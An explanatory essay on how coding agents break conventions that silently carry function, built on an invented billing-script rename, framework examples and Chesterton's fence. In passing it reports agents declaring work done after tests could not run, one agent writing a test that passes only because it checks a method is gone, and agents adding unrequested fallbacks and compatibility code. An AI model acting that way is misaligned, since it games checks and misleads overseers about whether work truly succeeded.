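# How coding agents can detect the hidden function of conventions before changing them

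## Coding agents, conventions and the problem of unstated purpose

A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's files, runs commands and edits code with little step-by-step direction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The code an agent works on follows many conventions that the programming language doesn't require, such as giving test files the same prefix, keeping settings in one folder or running steps in a fixed order. Many of these conventions are only habits, but others have something that relies on them, such as a build tool or a colleague who looks for files in a certain place. An agent that removes one of those conventions while tidying the code disrupts whatever relied on it. The code usually doesn't show which conventions are only habits.

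An invented example shows how this goes wrong. One folder in a company's billing repository contains a dozen scripts with names like `send_reminders.py`, `apply_refunds.py` and `close_accounts.py`, but one script is named `invoices_nightly.py`. A developer asks a coding agent to make the names consistent. The agent searches the repository for `invoices_nightly` and finds an import in a test file and a mention in the README. It renames the script to `send_invoices.py`, updates both references and runs the test suite. Every test passes, and the agent reports that the work is done.

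At two in the morning, a job on a separate server runs every file whose name ends in `_nightly.py`. Until now there have been two, one for invoices and one for a stock recount. Tonight the job finds and runs only the recount, then exits normally. No invoices go out, and no error appears in any log. The company finds out some weeks later, when someone in accounts asks where the payments are.

The agent saved its work as a commit, which is "a single point in the Git history" according to the glossary of Git, the program most projects use to record the history of their code. The task was a refactoring, which Martin Fowler defines as restructuring code "without changing its observable behavior". The rename did change behaviour and caused a regression, meaning that something that worked before the change failed after it. It was also a silent failure, because there was no error message and no test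 failed.

The agent's text search was a crude form of static analysis, which means examining code without running it. A better tool would follow every import and function call, but it would not have found the job either. The link between the job and the script is an implicit dependency, one that no import, call or type declaration records. A pattern on another machine happens to match the end of a file name.

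Coding agents often rename things. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), a study of refactorings by coding agents, variable renames account for 7.6% of the total and parameter renames for 4.9%, both larger shares than among human refactorings. Silent failure is also a familiar problem. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, describes breakage with "no crash, no compilation error, and no test failure", and gives the example of a Python data-science library in which changing one default setting can shift a model's accuracy substantially.

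*ANTE* (2026) describes a real failure similar to the invoice case. An agent working on Django, a Python web framework, wrote a patch that passed every test for the task but broke login for any project that defines its own user account type. The agent had tried to run the authentication tests, but they failed to start, first because of a missing module and then because of the test settings. It then relied on its own script and submitted the patch. Fourteen other episodes in the same run ended the same way.

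Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how often agents break working code when a test exists to catch the damage. They gave ten agents chains of 20 consecutive requests built from the histories of 140 Python projects. In 23 to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request. Reading the code was not a reliable check either, since models asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time. Hidden tests exposed those mistakes. The invoice job's file pattern had no test, so the same method would have scored the rename as a success.

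### What the agent has in front of it

The language model inside a coding agent retains nothing from one call to the next, so before each call the surrounding program has to assemble the relevant information again and send it to the model, as *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) explains. This assembled text is the context. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list a folder, read a file, search for text or run the tests. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the context and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer. Valente built a small agent to document how such programs work, and its whole loop takes 18 lines of code.

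When a user's request reaches Codex, the context already contains general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the permissions that apply, any standing instructions from the user or project, and the current folder (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for a Claude Code session, where tokens are the word fragments that models process. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, and the request itself, to fix a login bug, takes 45. The agent then opens four files (6,900 tokens), searches for one term (600), makes its edits, runs the tests (1,200) and closes with a summary that ends "All tests pass."

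That session opens with material that includes the most recent commits and some notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. But those commits will rarely include the one that introduced a file suffix two years ago, so the agent has to think to ask for it.

Four files is also a small part of most projects. The 100 repositories in *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contain 1,026 files on average. *SWE-sweep* told agents to find and fix whatever bugs a repository contained, with no hints, and the best of seven models fixed 4.7% of 4,068 known bugs. On a subset of 20 repositories, the same model fixed 75.3% once the prompt included the original bug reports, which suggests how much depends on knowing where to look. These figures do not carry over directly to conventions. If anything, they overstate the agent's chances with the invoice job, because *SWE-sweep* included only bugs that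 a reader could discover from the repository alone.

A project can supply some of the missing knowledge in an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how to work there. About 71% of the files examined in *Agent READMEs* (2025) gave implementation details such as style guidelines, and about 68% described the system's architecture. One line about the server and its `_nightly.py` pattern would have saved the invoices if it had reached the agent's context, but it might not have. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that some of them, including OpenCode and Mistral Vibe, load an AGENTS.md file from a subfolder only when the agent reads a file within that subfolder. An agent renaming billing scripts has no reason to open the folder that describes the servers, so it could miss a line stored there. Anthropic's documentation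 warns that Claude Code can also lose a rule loaded this way when a long session fills the context and the program condenses the conversation into a summary.

Some relevant knowledge is not in any file. Suppose the billing team adopted the suffix after the server ran a half-finished script and charged some customers twice. The team agreed on the remedy in a chat thread, and an administrator set up the pattern on the server. The agent could have learned of the danger from the incident, the thread or the server's configuration, but none of them is in the repository. Lopopolo (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, writes in *Harness engineering* that whatever an agent cannot reach in its context while running "effectively doesn't exist", including what is in shared documents, chat threads and people's heads. His team moved as much of this knowledge as it could into the repository. It had the advantage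 of starting with an empty repository in which Codex wrote every line, whereas a ten-year-old billing system has no such record of how its conventions arose. Lopopolo cautions against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

Changes in one repository are connected to other repositories often enough to matter. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.73 million pull requests (proposed changes that await merging) in 103 families of related software projects and found that 109,233 of them, about 6%, linked explicitly to another repository in the same family. This count excludes connections that nobody wrote down. Even with access to all the relevant repositories, the best agent setup completed only 42.5% of tasks that required changes in several of them. In 38% of its failures, it missed that one of the repositories needed any change.

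Having the right code open is not always enough, either. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, running on a model that is now old, which solved 19.1% of a set of specialised programming tasks. Giving it the source code of everything the solution depended on raised that rate by only about a fifth. In one failed task, the agent was working on a search system that converts users' queries and stored passages into lists of numbers and compares them. The project wraps each query in a template before converting it, and passages need the same template for the numbers to be properly comparable, but no comment or document states this. The agent converted the passages without the template, and its code ran without error but returned worse search results. Its recorded reasoning shows no sign that it suspected a gap, and nothing had prompted it to compare how the system handled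 queries and passages. A careful reader who did so might have noticed the template on one side and wondered about the other, so the knowledge was perhaps not as far out of reach as Jiang and colleagues suggest.

### Conventions that do something

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) introduced the problem of automatically inferring a project's conventions from its code. It defines a coding convention as "a syntactic restriction not imposed by a programming language's grammar" and deals with names and formatting. A slightly wider definition is more useful for agents: a convention is any regularity in the naming, placement, order or style of a project's code that the programming language does not require. Programmers take even cosmetic conventions seriously. About a third of the code reviews in the 2014 study contained comments about following conventions.

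A convention is functional if breaking it changes how some consumer behaves. The consumer may be a framework, a build or test tool, a script, another program or a person. Names, locations and order can all become functional, typically because a program looks things up by pattern or position. In the billing folder, starting names with a verb is probably a plain convention, while the `_nightly` ending is a functional one. The agent dropped the ending to follow the verb convention, and it had reason to, because most names in the folder started with a verb and the ending was an exception.

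A convention is a norm if people expect contributors to follow it. Norms have a scope and sometimes exceptions. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of agents breaking norms, with different consequences. Jinja, a Python library for page templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. An agent's patch passed all 171 functional checks for its task but left out the entry. This omission affects only people who read the changelog, since the program runs the same without the entry. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before passing text to an encoder that cannot accept them. An agent added a new route to that encoder without the repair and passed all 18 checks. This omission affects anyone whose text contains such characters.

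### Dependence, purpose and permission

Before renaming `invoices_nightly.py`, an agent needs to know whether anything depends on the naming convention, what the convention is for, and whether the agent is allowed to change it. Evidence that settles one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered.

Renaming the script and waiting a night would show whether the job currently depends on its name, though the test has drawbacks. It would not show why the job selects files by suffix when it could run the whole folder.

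A convention's purpose is the reason behind it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Precedent or Intent?* that existing code reveals what earlier developers chose but rarely why. A chain of `if` statements where a lookup table would do may reflect an old requirement or one programmer's taste. *Rasoi* (2026), a study of visual tools for reviewing agents' changes, similarly notes that code and comments do not always explain why a workflow runs in a particular order. Knowing the purpose can widen an agent's options. If the suffix exists to keep unfinished scripts from running, then only the ending matters, and `send_invoices_nightly.py` would have worked for both the folder and the server. Over time, a convention's original purpose can also stop matching what depends on it. A team may remember that a prefix was meant for a build tool it abandoned years ago, even though nothing depends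 on the prefix any more. Or a second script may come to rely on a pattern that someone introduced for a different reason.

Permission to change a convention depends on people as well as code. An agent may change a functional convention if it has the authority to do so and can update every consumer at the same time. It may have to leave a purely cosmetic one alone if the project's maintainers want to keep it. The developer who asked for consistent names did, in a sense, authorise a rename, but is unlikely to have agreed to one that stopped the invoices.

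An agent can draw on five signals to answer these questions. Change history shows which files developers have tended to change in the same commits. This pattern, called co-change coupling, may point to a link that no import records. Consistency, meaning how uniformly a project follows a convention and where it departs from it, can help the agent judge whether the convention is a deliberate rule or a coincidence. Recorded reasons in commit messages, comments and old discussions may explain what a convention is for. Written rules in instruction files and contribution guides set out what the maintainers expect of anyone who edits the code. A trial change is a reversible edit the agent makes to see what breaks.

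## How a name, a location or an order can carry function

Many widely used tools find their inputs by pattern, like the server job in the invoice example, so developers don't have to keep a list up to date. Giving a file the right name, or putting it in the right folder, also registers it with the tool. But no line of code then mentions the file, so a later change to its name or location can unregister it without anyone noticing. Order can matter too, when a program treats the first or last item differently from the rest.

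### Names

Pytest, a program that runs tests for Python projects, searches a project's folders for files whose names match `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`. Within those files, it collects functions whose names start with `test`, according to pytest's *Good Integration Practices*. Suppose an agent renames `test_refunds.py` to `refund_checks.py`. Pytest skips the file, runs the remaining tests and reports that they pass. The skipped tests might have caught the agent's next mistake. The only sign of the problem is a lower count of collected tests in pytest's output. coatless-py-pkg's *TS004*, an automated check for Python packages, looks for misnamed test files for this reason.

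A project can replace pytest's default patterns for finding tests, so an agent that knows the defaults can still misjudge what a file name does. pytest's *Changing standard (Python) test discovery* includes a configuration that looks for `check` instead of `test`. With that configuration, renaming `check_refunds.py` to `test_refunds.py` to match the default would remove the file from the test run.

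In Spring Data, a Java library for working with databases, a method's name can specify an entire query. A developer can declare a method called `findByLastnameAndFirstname` without writing any code for it. Spring's *Defining Query Methods* explains that the library reads everything after the first `By` as conditions, so this method finds records that match both names. Changing `Lastname` to `Surname` causes an error if the records have no `Surname` field, because Spring checks the field names when it creates the query. Other renames produce a valid query with a different meaning. For example, the keyword table in Spring's *JPA Query Methods* shows that renaming `findByAgeLessThan` to `findByAgeLessThanEqual` would add people of exactly the given age to the results.

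Spring treats most words between `find` and `By` in a method name as description, so adding one for clarity is usually safe. But the library reserves a few names, including `findById`, which always searches the primary key (the field that uniquely identifies a record). Spring's documentation gives the example of a `User` record whose primary key is called `pk` and that also has an ordinary field called `id`. There, `findById` searches `pk` and `findUserById` searches `id`. If an agent renames `findById` to `findUserById` and updates every caller, the code still compiles because both fields hold the same type of number, but the program looks up users by the wrong field.

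### Locations

Next.js, a framework for building websites, turns folders into web addresses. To add a page at `/blog`, a developer creates a `blog` folder inside the `app` folder and puts a `page.tsx` file in it, as Next.js' *defining routes* describes. Without a page or route file, the folder has no public address, according to Next.js' *Project structure and organization*. If an agent moves the folder's contents to `articles`, the site can still build without error, but anyone who follows an old link to `/blog` gets a "not found" page. Renaming `page.tsx` to the more descriptive `BlogPage.tsx` also removes the address. The developer gets no warning unless a test requests the old address. The framework depends on these names, and so does everyone who has saved or published a link to the page.

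In the programming language Go, code inside a folder named `internal` can be imported only by code under that folder's parent. In an example from Go's documentation, files under `foo` can import the code in `foo/internal/baz`, but a file in the neighbouring `crash` folder can't. The `go` command, which builds Go programs, reads the folder name and enforces the rule. Moving `foo/internal` to `foo/bar/internal` therefore causes a build error if code elsewhere in `foo` still needs it.

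If an agent renames `internal` to `shared` and updates the imports, the program still builds and behaves as before. But code elsewhere can now import and rely on something its developers meant to keep private. They may find out only when they want to change it and discover that the change would break somebody else's program. Testing the program straight after the rename wouldn't reveal this, because the convention's function was to prevent future imports.

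### Order

In CSS, two rules can set the same property of the same element. The browser chooses between them by comparing, among other things, where the rules came from and how specifically they describe the element. If the rules are still tied, the last one applies, as MDN's *Introduction to the CSS cascade* explains. Suppose a stylesheet makes `.notice` boxes grey and, further down, makes `.alert` boxes red. A box with both classes is red. An agent that sorts the rules alphabetically puts `.alert` first, and the box turns grey. The browser reports no error, and a test that checks only the page's text still passes.

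The order of imports can matter too. Most imports make another file's code available under some name, but others are there for what the imported file does as it loads. In JavaScript, for example, `import "./set-language"` might set the program's language. If the next line imports a file that formats dates as it loads, that file relies on the language already being set. Swapping the two lines can make it crash or, if it falls back on a default language, format the dates in the wrong language without an error. The code shows that the program needs `set-language`, but not that it has to come first. The import-ordering rule in eslint-plugin-import, a set of checks for JavaScript, can warn about such an import but won't move it automatically, because moving it might change what the program does.

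### Go's operating-system suffixes

Go projects often contain different versions of the same code for different operating systems, and a file's name can determine which version goes into a build. The `go` command includes `dns_windows.go` when it builds for Windows and ignores it otherwise, as Cheney explains in *How to use conditional compilation with the go build tool*. The command checks file name suffixes against a list of operating systems in Go's source code. When Go's maintainers add a system to the list, existing files with that suffix can be excluded from builds for other systems without anyone editing them.

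This happened when Android joined the list. At the time, the `go` command applied the rule to a file named `android.go` as well as to names like `sound_android.go`, so existing programs with an `android.go` file lost that file from every other build. Russ Cox, a Go maintainer posting as rsc in *cmd/go* (2014), proposed that the rule apply only to names with an underscore and something before it. He accepted that the change would break projects that relied on `darwin.go` being built only for macOS, but argued that keeping the rule would break more. The documentation had always described the narrower rule he proposed, so those projects relied on behaviour that Go had never promised.

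Many Go files had the suffix `_unix.go`, but the `go` command ignored it. Each file instead listed its operating systems in a build constraint, a comment near the top that the command does read. According to an early request on Go's issue tracker, the standard library had 29 such files. Of these, 22 listed the same six systems, but the others varied, and one included Windows. The reply was that Go shouldn't define what "unix" meant, and that readers should rely on the constraints rather than the file names.

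Rob Pike, one of Go's designers, reopened the question in *cmd/go* (2017). He wanted the `go` command to recognise `_unix.go` just as it recognised `_windows.go`, because developers had to update long lists of systems whenever Go supported a new one. Another contributor surveyed the standard library again and found nine combinations of systems among 41 uses of the suffix. Two included Windows and three included Plan 9, which Go treats separately from Unix. Cox put the proposal on hold until someone could show a need outside the standard library.

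The maintainers eventually accepted both a `_unix.go` suffix and a `unix` constraint. When Ian Lance Taylor implemented them, he found that many existing files already had names ending in `_unix.go`, and that applying the new rule to them would break builds. A file has to satisfy both its suffix and any constraint in its comment, so a `_unix.go` file would have dropped out of Windows builds even if its comment included Windows. Files with that suffix and no constraint, which had previously gone into every build, would have dropped out of Windows builds too.

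Cox, posting as rsc in *cmd/go* (2022), proposed keeping the `unix` constraint and dropping the filename suffix, and the maintainers agreed two weeks later. According to Go's release notes, since version 1.19 a developer can write `//go:build unix` at the top of a file to cover 12 systems, including Linux and Solaris. The constraint affects only files that contain that line, whereas the suffix would have affected every file with that ending, whether or not the developer intended it.

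The maintainers avoided the breakage by checking what the existing names were doing, and the trial implementation revealed collisions that years of discussion had not settled. But `_unix.go` still looks as if it works like `_linux.go`. In *go build of a _unix.go file still used under windows* (2023), a thread on Go's mailing list, a programmer who had made that assumption suggested adding a warning to the documentation. An agent could make the same mistake by renaming `signals_linux.go` to `signals_unix.go` to cover macOS too. If the file contains no build constraint, the rename removes the restriction and adds the file to Windows builds. This may cause a compilation error, but only when somebody builds for Windows.

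In a reply to Cox's *draft design for // +build replacement* (2020), Roger Peppe hoped that Go would eventually stop reading build constraints from file names. This was partly because adding a processor type to Go's list can change how Go treats existing files, as adding the Android operating system had done.

### Which conventions are functional

Code can state a dependency explicitly instead of relying on a name. If `signals_unix.go` contains the line `//go:build unix`, a developer can rename it `signals.go` without changing which systems include it. Similarly, a developer using Spring can attach a query to a method with an `@Query` annotation, and the method's name then no longer determines the query.

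Pure style has no consumer. The choice between single and double quotes in Python, for example, usually makes no difference to anything that reads the program, though a project may have a norm about it. A convention that helps human readers is harder to classify, because people can be consumers too. If an administrator deletes every database table that starts with `tmp_` at the end of each month, the prefix is functional, and if an agent gives it to a permanent table, the administrator will delete that table too. The `_unix` suffix mostly hints at what a file contains. Removing it makes the file harder to find, but nobody follows a procedure that depends on it. The boundary is a matter of degree, since a confused reader may make a mistake.

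Suppose every measurement a billing program records has a name starting with `billing_`, and the only thing that uses the prefix is a query behind a dashboard on another service. Dropping the prefix changes nothing in the program, but the dashboard goes blank, and an alert based on the same query may never fire. The convention is functional because the definition covers any consumer, including one outside the program. If the dashboard queried a single measurement by its full name, it would depend on that name rather than on a convention, but an agent would need to be just as careful about changing it.

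Suppose a program looks up prices in a file sorted by product number. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the product, and repeats. The file has entries for products 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and an agent adds product 15 at the end. When the program looks for 15, it finds 30 in the middle, discards everything after it, and reports that product 15 doesn't exist. It still finds all the old products, so the existing tests pass. A "keep this list sorted" comment would make the convention easier to discover, but the program depends on the order with or without it. If the program first loaded the whole file into a lookup table, the order wouldn't matter, even though the file would look the same.

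A convention stops being functional once its last consumer is gone, as the `_nightly` ending would if the billing company shut down its server. But a consumer can remain after the thing the convention was made for is gone. Go's list of operating systems still contains `nacl`, which Go no longer supports, and a comment warns developers not to remove entries because the `go` command uses them to match file names. If someone deleted `nacl` as obsolete, the command would stop restricting old files ending in `_nacl.go` to that system and could include them in builds for every other system.

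### Why static analysis misses these links

Static analysis can't follow a link that exists only because two pieces of text match. One such link involves the same list in Go's source code, which is stored in a variable called `KnownOS`. To get the list, a small program called `gengoos.go` opens the source file as plain text and searches for a line that starts with `var KnownOS`, instead of importing the variable.

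A renaming tool that follows references would update every ordinary use of `KnownOS` but leave this search unchanged. The next run of `gengoos.go` would then find no matching line, write no files and finish without an error. The files from earlier runs would remain, so the problem might stay hidden until Go added another operating system. The list's layout also matters, because a blank line between two entries would crash `gengoos.go`, even though the compiler would ignore it. In this case, a text search for `KnownOS` would have found the link, and a comment above the list also mentions it.

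Text search fails when a program assembles a name from pieces. Suppose a Python program offers several export formats and picks the function by joining `export_` to the format the user chose. No line outside the definition contains the name `export_csv`. Text search and static analysis could both miss the call, and a tool that looks for unused code might flag the function for deletion. If someone deleted it, users would discover the error when they next tried to export a CSV file.

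Looking up parts of a program by name while it runs is called reflection, and it has long been difficult for analysis tools to handle. Landman, Serebrenik and Vinju concluded in *Challenges for Static Analysis of Java Reflection* (2017) that analysis tools could not ignore reflection in 78% of the Java projects they examined. Frameworks use reflection heavily because they have to work with code that is written later.

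Links between languages cause similar trouble. Spring lets a developer write the query for a Java method in a separate XML file, under a name such as `User.findByLastname`. By default, Spring uses the written query if there is one and otherwise derives a query from the method's name. Suppose the written query also leaves out closed accounts, and an agent renames the method to `findUsersByLastname`. The Java compiler doesn't read the XML file, so it reports no error. Spring finds no written query under the new name, so it derives one, and the results now include closed accounts.

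An analysis tool can check for conventions that its developers know about. For example, the *TS004* check compares file names with pytest's default patterns. But no general tool comes with a rule for one company's `_nightly.py` job, so an agent has to find such a job in other ways.

### What an agent kept and dropped in a migration

Coding agents also read comments, strings and names, so they could notice links that static analysis misses. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) tested how well an agent preserved a system's behaviour when it had the relevant source code. They asked Claude Code to rewrite 12 features of a shopping mall management system in C#. The system was written in Visual Basic 6 and was more than two decades old. The agent also received instruction files describing how the old code was organised. It attempted each feature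 once, with no human feedback.

Alves, who maintains the system, listed 331 details that the new version had to reproduce: 160 rules, such as validations and calculations, and 171 database operations. The agent reproduced 70% of them, but the rate fell from 92% for the simplest features to 47% for the most complex. In 94 of the 100 failures the agent omitted the detail, and in the other six it wrote something incorrect.

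The agent tended to keep rules that the old code expressed as explicit checks and to drop rules that took effect less visibly. For example, the old code loaded only brands with an ID above zero, which kept invalid records out of the list. Nothing labelled this condition as a rule, and the agent left it out for both brands and colours. It also dropped a rule that protected certain codes from deletion, including one code whose value the program loaded from the database at startup.

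The agent also did best when a feature's rules were together in the main classes, and it often missed rules scattered through the code behind on-screen forms. It reproduced more than 90% of the rules in three of the four medium-complexity features, but in only one of the six simple ones.

These results come from one system and one agent, running on a model that is no longer the newest. A second engineer who reviewed the 160 rules agreed with Alves's verdict on 93% of them, so the overall count looks reliable. The contrast between explicit and implicit rules is less certain, because Alves and colleagues drew it from examples and did not report separate success rates. A migration is also a harder test than a rename, because any detail the agent fails to reproduce is lost.

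The largest feature handled purchase requests. When a request needed approval, the old program could email its approvers, and the request stayed pending until they acted. The agent's version saved every request as open and sent no email. The approval process depended on that email, though it might have looked like a courtesy.

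## The argument for leaving alone what one does not understand

The billing agent dropped the `_nightly` ending because it saw no use for it. Programmers have a well-known warning against this, borrowed from an essay about family life. In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton imagines a reformer who finds a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain what it is for. Chesterton applied the principle "to convention as well as to conviction".

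The argument starts from the fact that somebody built the fence. People seldom build things at random, so the builder probably had "some reason for thinking it would be a good thing for somebody". A passer-by who sees no purpose in the fence has probably overlooked something, and the reason may still hold. Nobody can judge a reason without knowing what it is, so the reformer should find it before removing the fence.

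Chesterton accepts that someone who learns a fence's purpose may still remove it, having decided that the purpose was always bad, has become bad, or no longer matters. He gives the example of a duchess who sees no reason not to play leapfrog, and says she should work out which principle or prejudice she would be violating before she plays.

### Testing the argument on code

Some code, unlike Chesterton's fence, was not deliberately put where it is. A program that sets up new projects may create the same empty folders every time, whether or not anyone wants them. A programmer may start a new script by copying an old one, including a 30-second pause that only the old script needed.

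Language models can write precautions that no past problem prompted. *Chesterton's Fence is no more* (2025) gives the example of a function that reads one value from a database. If the connection fails, the function tries again, up to five times in all, waiting longer each time. A language model had over-engineered a simple call, but a programmer reading it might once have assumed that the team added the retries after an outage. The retries might still get the program through a brief network fault.

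The reason for a convention can also stop applying. The 30-second pause may have given a slow server time to respond, and the company may since have replaced the server. But removing a convention can still be unsafe after its original reason is gone, as the `nacl` entry in Go's list of operating systems shows.

Finding no purpose for a convention is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was likely to uncover one. Suppose half of the odd-looking names in a project serve some purpose. If an agent's search would uncover such a purpose nine times in ten, then finding nothing leaves a 9% chance that a given name has one. If the search would uncover it only one time in ten, the chance is still 47%, barely lower than before the search. Reading a whole file is a thorough search when only that file can call the function in question. The search for `invoices_nightly` was poor because the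 pattern that mattered was on another machine.

If the programmer who wrote some code has left and nobody recorded the reason for it, a team may be unable to find that reason. A team that took Chesterton literally, and insisted on finding the reason first, could then never remove the code. Chesterton accepts this consequence for the family, saying that people who don't see its use "had much better preserve it".

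### Functions that nobody intended

Someone can know exactly why a thing exists and still not know what now depends on it. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, noticed this when very simple changes to widely used code libraries caused failures in distant systems. His observation, now called Hyrum's law, is that once enough people use a piece of software, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever behavior its developers documented. For example, users may come to rely on a library's speed even if its developers never guaranteed it.

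The same can happen inside one company. A function returns a customer's orders with the newest first, only because the database stores them that way. Another team builds a page that shows the first order in the list as "your latest order". An agent that investigates why the newest come first will correctly find that nobody chose this. If it then sorts the orders by price, the page shows the wrong one. The agent has done what Chesterton asked and still caused a silent failure, so it also needs to look for code that depends on the existing behavior.

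Hyrum's law gives no estimate of how likely it is that anyone relies on a particular behaviour, and a billing folder has far fewer users than a Google library. An agent that followed the law as a rule could make almost no changes. Michael Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, points out that users can force maintainers to keep compatibility they don't want. Go's maintainers refused to let users do this with `darwin.go`.

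Feathers also observes that developers usually learn of a break quickly, because people complain. This helps when a program crashes, but less so with the invoices, since customers rarely complain that they haven't been billed.

### What people's surroundings reveal about their wishes

Chesterton infers a purpose from the fact that somebody built the fence. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns a related inference into an algorithm for robots. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. The shortest route goes through a vase, and she forgets to mention that the robot shouldn't break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for a while and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care. The robot learns much less about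 the carpet, because the room would look the same whether or not she minded walking on it.

To make this inference, the algorithm considers different preferences Alice might have, written θ, such as a strong or weak dislike of broken vases. For each θ, it works out every path she could have taken before the robot arrived, and how likely she would have been to take it. It then adds up the probabilities of the paths that end with the room in its present state, s:

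p(s | θ) = Σ p(path | θ)

The algorithm looks for the preferences θ that make the present state most probable, giving some weight to how plausible those preferences were beforehand. It then combines these preferences with the instruction to go to the door, and the robot plans a route that satisfies both.

The evidence grows stronger the longer people have been around. If Alice didn't care about the vase and had a one-in-ten chance of breaking it on each trip, it would survive one trip 90% of the time but 20 trips only about 12% of the time. Similarly, a file ending that has survived 20 rounds of renaming in its folder is better evidence of a purpose than one that has survived a single round.

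An agent can also learn from what people have avoided. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. The robot can infer from the lack of footprints that people have kept off the carpet on purpose. If 40 files send email through the company's own function when each could have called the mail library directly, a coding agent might similarly infer that programmers avoided direct calls on purpose.

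Shah and colleagues tried the algorithm in five small simulated worlds. When they gave it Alice's starting point, it behaved as intended in four of them. They compared it with a simpler rule that penalised any departure from the current state, which is roughly what a ban on touching unfamiliar code would do. In a world where a toy train ran around a track, the robot following the simpler rule broke the train to keep it in the same place.

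The algorithm failed when the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked. It could then infer nothing about her wishes from the unbroken vase, and the robot broke it. A strange file name in a folder that nobody has opened for years is similar, because nobody has had an occasion to change it.

The inference also depends on strong assumptions. Alice must nearly always make the better choice when the difference matters to her, though she may act almost at random when it doesn't. The robot must know how its world works, so that it can tell what would have happened without her. Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, and they fit a software team less well than they fit Alice. Programmers work to deadlines and often don't know what their colleagues have relied on. They may leave something in place only because they are afraid to touch it, in which case its survival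 doesn't show that they found it useful.

Apparent effort can also mislead an agent. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which a robot should leave standing because nobody would have gone to such trouble without caring about the result. But a coding agent can write an elaborate retry system in seconds, so elaborate code is no longer good evidence that anyone cared about it.

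### The thicket objection

*Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, a post on the blog Perhaps worth considering, argues that coding agents already follow Chesterton's principle too faithfully. For example, if a developer adds a feature one day and asks an agent to replace it the next, the agent builds the replacement but also writes a fallback to keep the old version working, as if customers had depended on it for years.

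The post attributes this to a lack of memory. Agents rarely know why anything is there, so they assume everything is there for a reason. As a project grows, it picks up restrictions and special cases, few of them critical. Each later agent treats them all as critical and writes code to work around them. That code adds restrictions of its own, which the next agent also preserves. Before long the project has so many restrictions that working out which ones matter takes enormous effort. Large organisations develop the same problem when staff change often, but people could never create it this quickly.

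If this is right, it undermines the inference that a convention has a function because it has survived. The fallback is still there because one agent didn't know whether it could remove it, and the next agent takes its presence as a sign that someone wants it.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists another incident of this behaviour, in which an agent working on a deployment script wrote wrappers to preserve an outdated interface when it could have updated the existing function. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, written for Claude Opus 4.5, tells the model not to write fallbacks for situations that can't happen, or compatibility code when it can change the original.

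There is also evidence that agents' code accumulates clutter. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 agents write programs and then extend them over several rounds. The agents began each round with the code but without the earlier conversation, so they were about as forgetful as the thicket post describes. The share of duplicated or needlessly wordy lines rose in 75.5% of the runs and was 2.3 times as high as in 473 open-source Python projects. Asking for better code cut the initial share by up to about a third but didn't slow its growth. These figures cover all kinds of clutter, so they can't show how much came from excessive caution.

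In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents remove code that has outlived its purpose. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it made working tests fail. They then asked agents to clean up. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed only 23% of the 200 cleanup tasks, although it deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average. When three of the models tried 40 of the tasks with instructions that didn't mention cleanup, the share of obsolete lines they deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points.

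Agents in the same experiment also removed too much. A DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method and added another to support it, but Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed. Kimi then wrote a test that passed because it checked only that the method was gone. Every model broke something that had worked at least once, and this happened in 115 of 1,400 runs altogether. The agents could not look up the code's history because Yuan and colleagues had removed it.

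Unnecessary changes can do more damage than leaving old code alone. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (2026) describes a test in which five language models updated 100 files from an old version of WordPress to a recent version of PHP, with instructions to preserve the files' behaviour. Before any edits, 83 of the files were compatible with the newer PHP. No model ended with more than 59 compatible files, and most of the losses came from files that didn't need changing. Leaving every file alone would also have failed, because 17 of the originals were incompatible.

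### How hard to look

*Chesterton's Fence is no more* proposes treating any behaviour without a test as unnecessary and safe to remove. This rule gives teams a good reason to write tests, and it might work in a new project whose developers agreed to it from the start. But in the billing repository, the rule would have allowed the rename, because no test covered the server's file pattern.

The thicket objection does change the odds. Suppose only a tenth of a project's odd features serve a purpose, and an agent's search misses nine purposes in ten. If the search finds no purpose for a given feature, the chance that it has one is only 9%. That is low enough to justify deleting a spare fallback from an unreleased program, but too high for a script that sends a company's invoices, especially when one question to the developer might settle the matter.

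Chesterton's argument still supports a duty to look before removing something, and to look harder when a mistake would be harmful or hard to notice. Yesterday's fallback needs very little investigation, because the commit history shows that the feature is a day old, and the developer has already asked for its replacement. The agent still has to check that nothing else has started using it, which may take a single search. Before renaming `invoices_nightly.py`, the agent should find out what runs the script, which may mean asking someone who can see the server.

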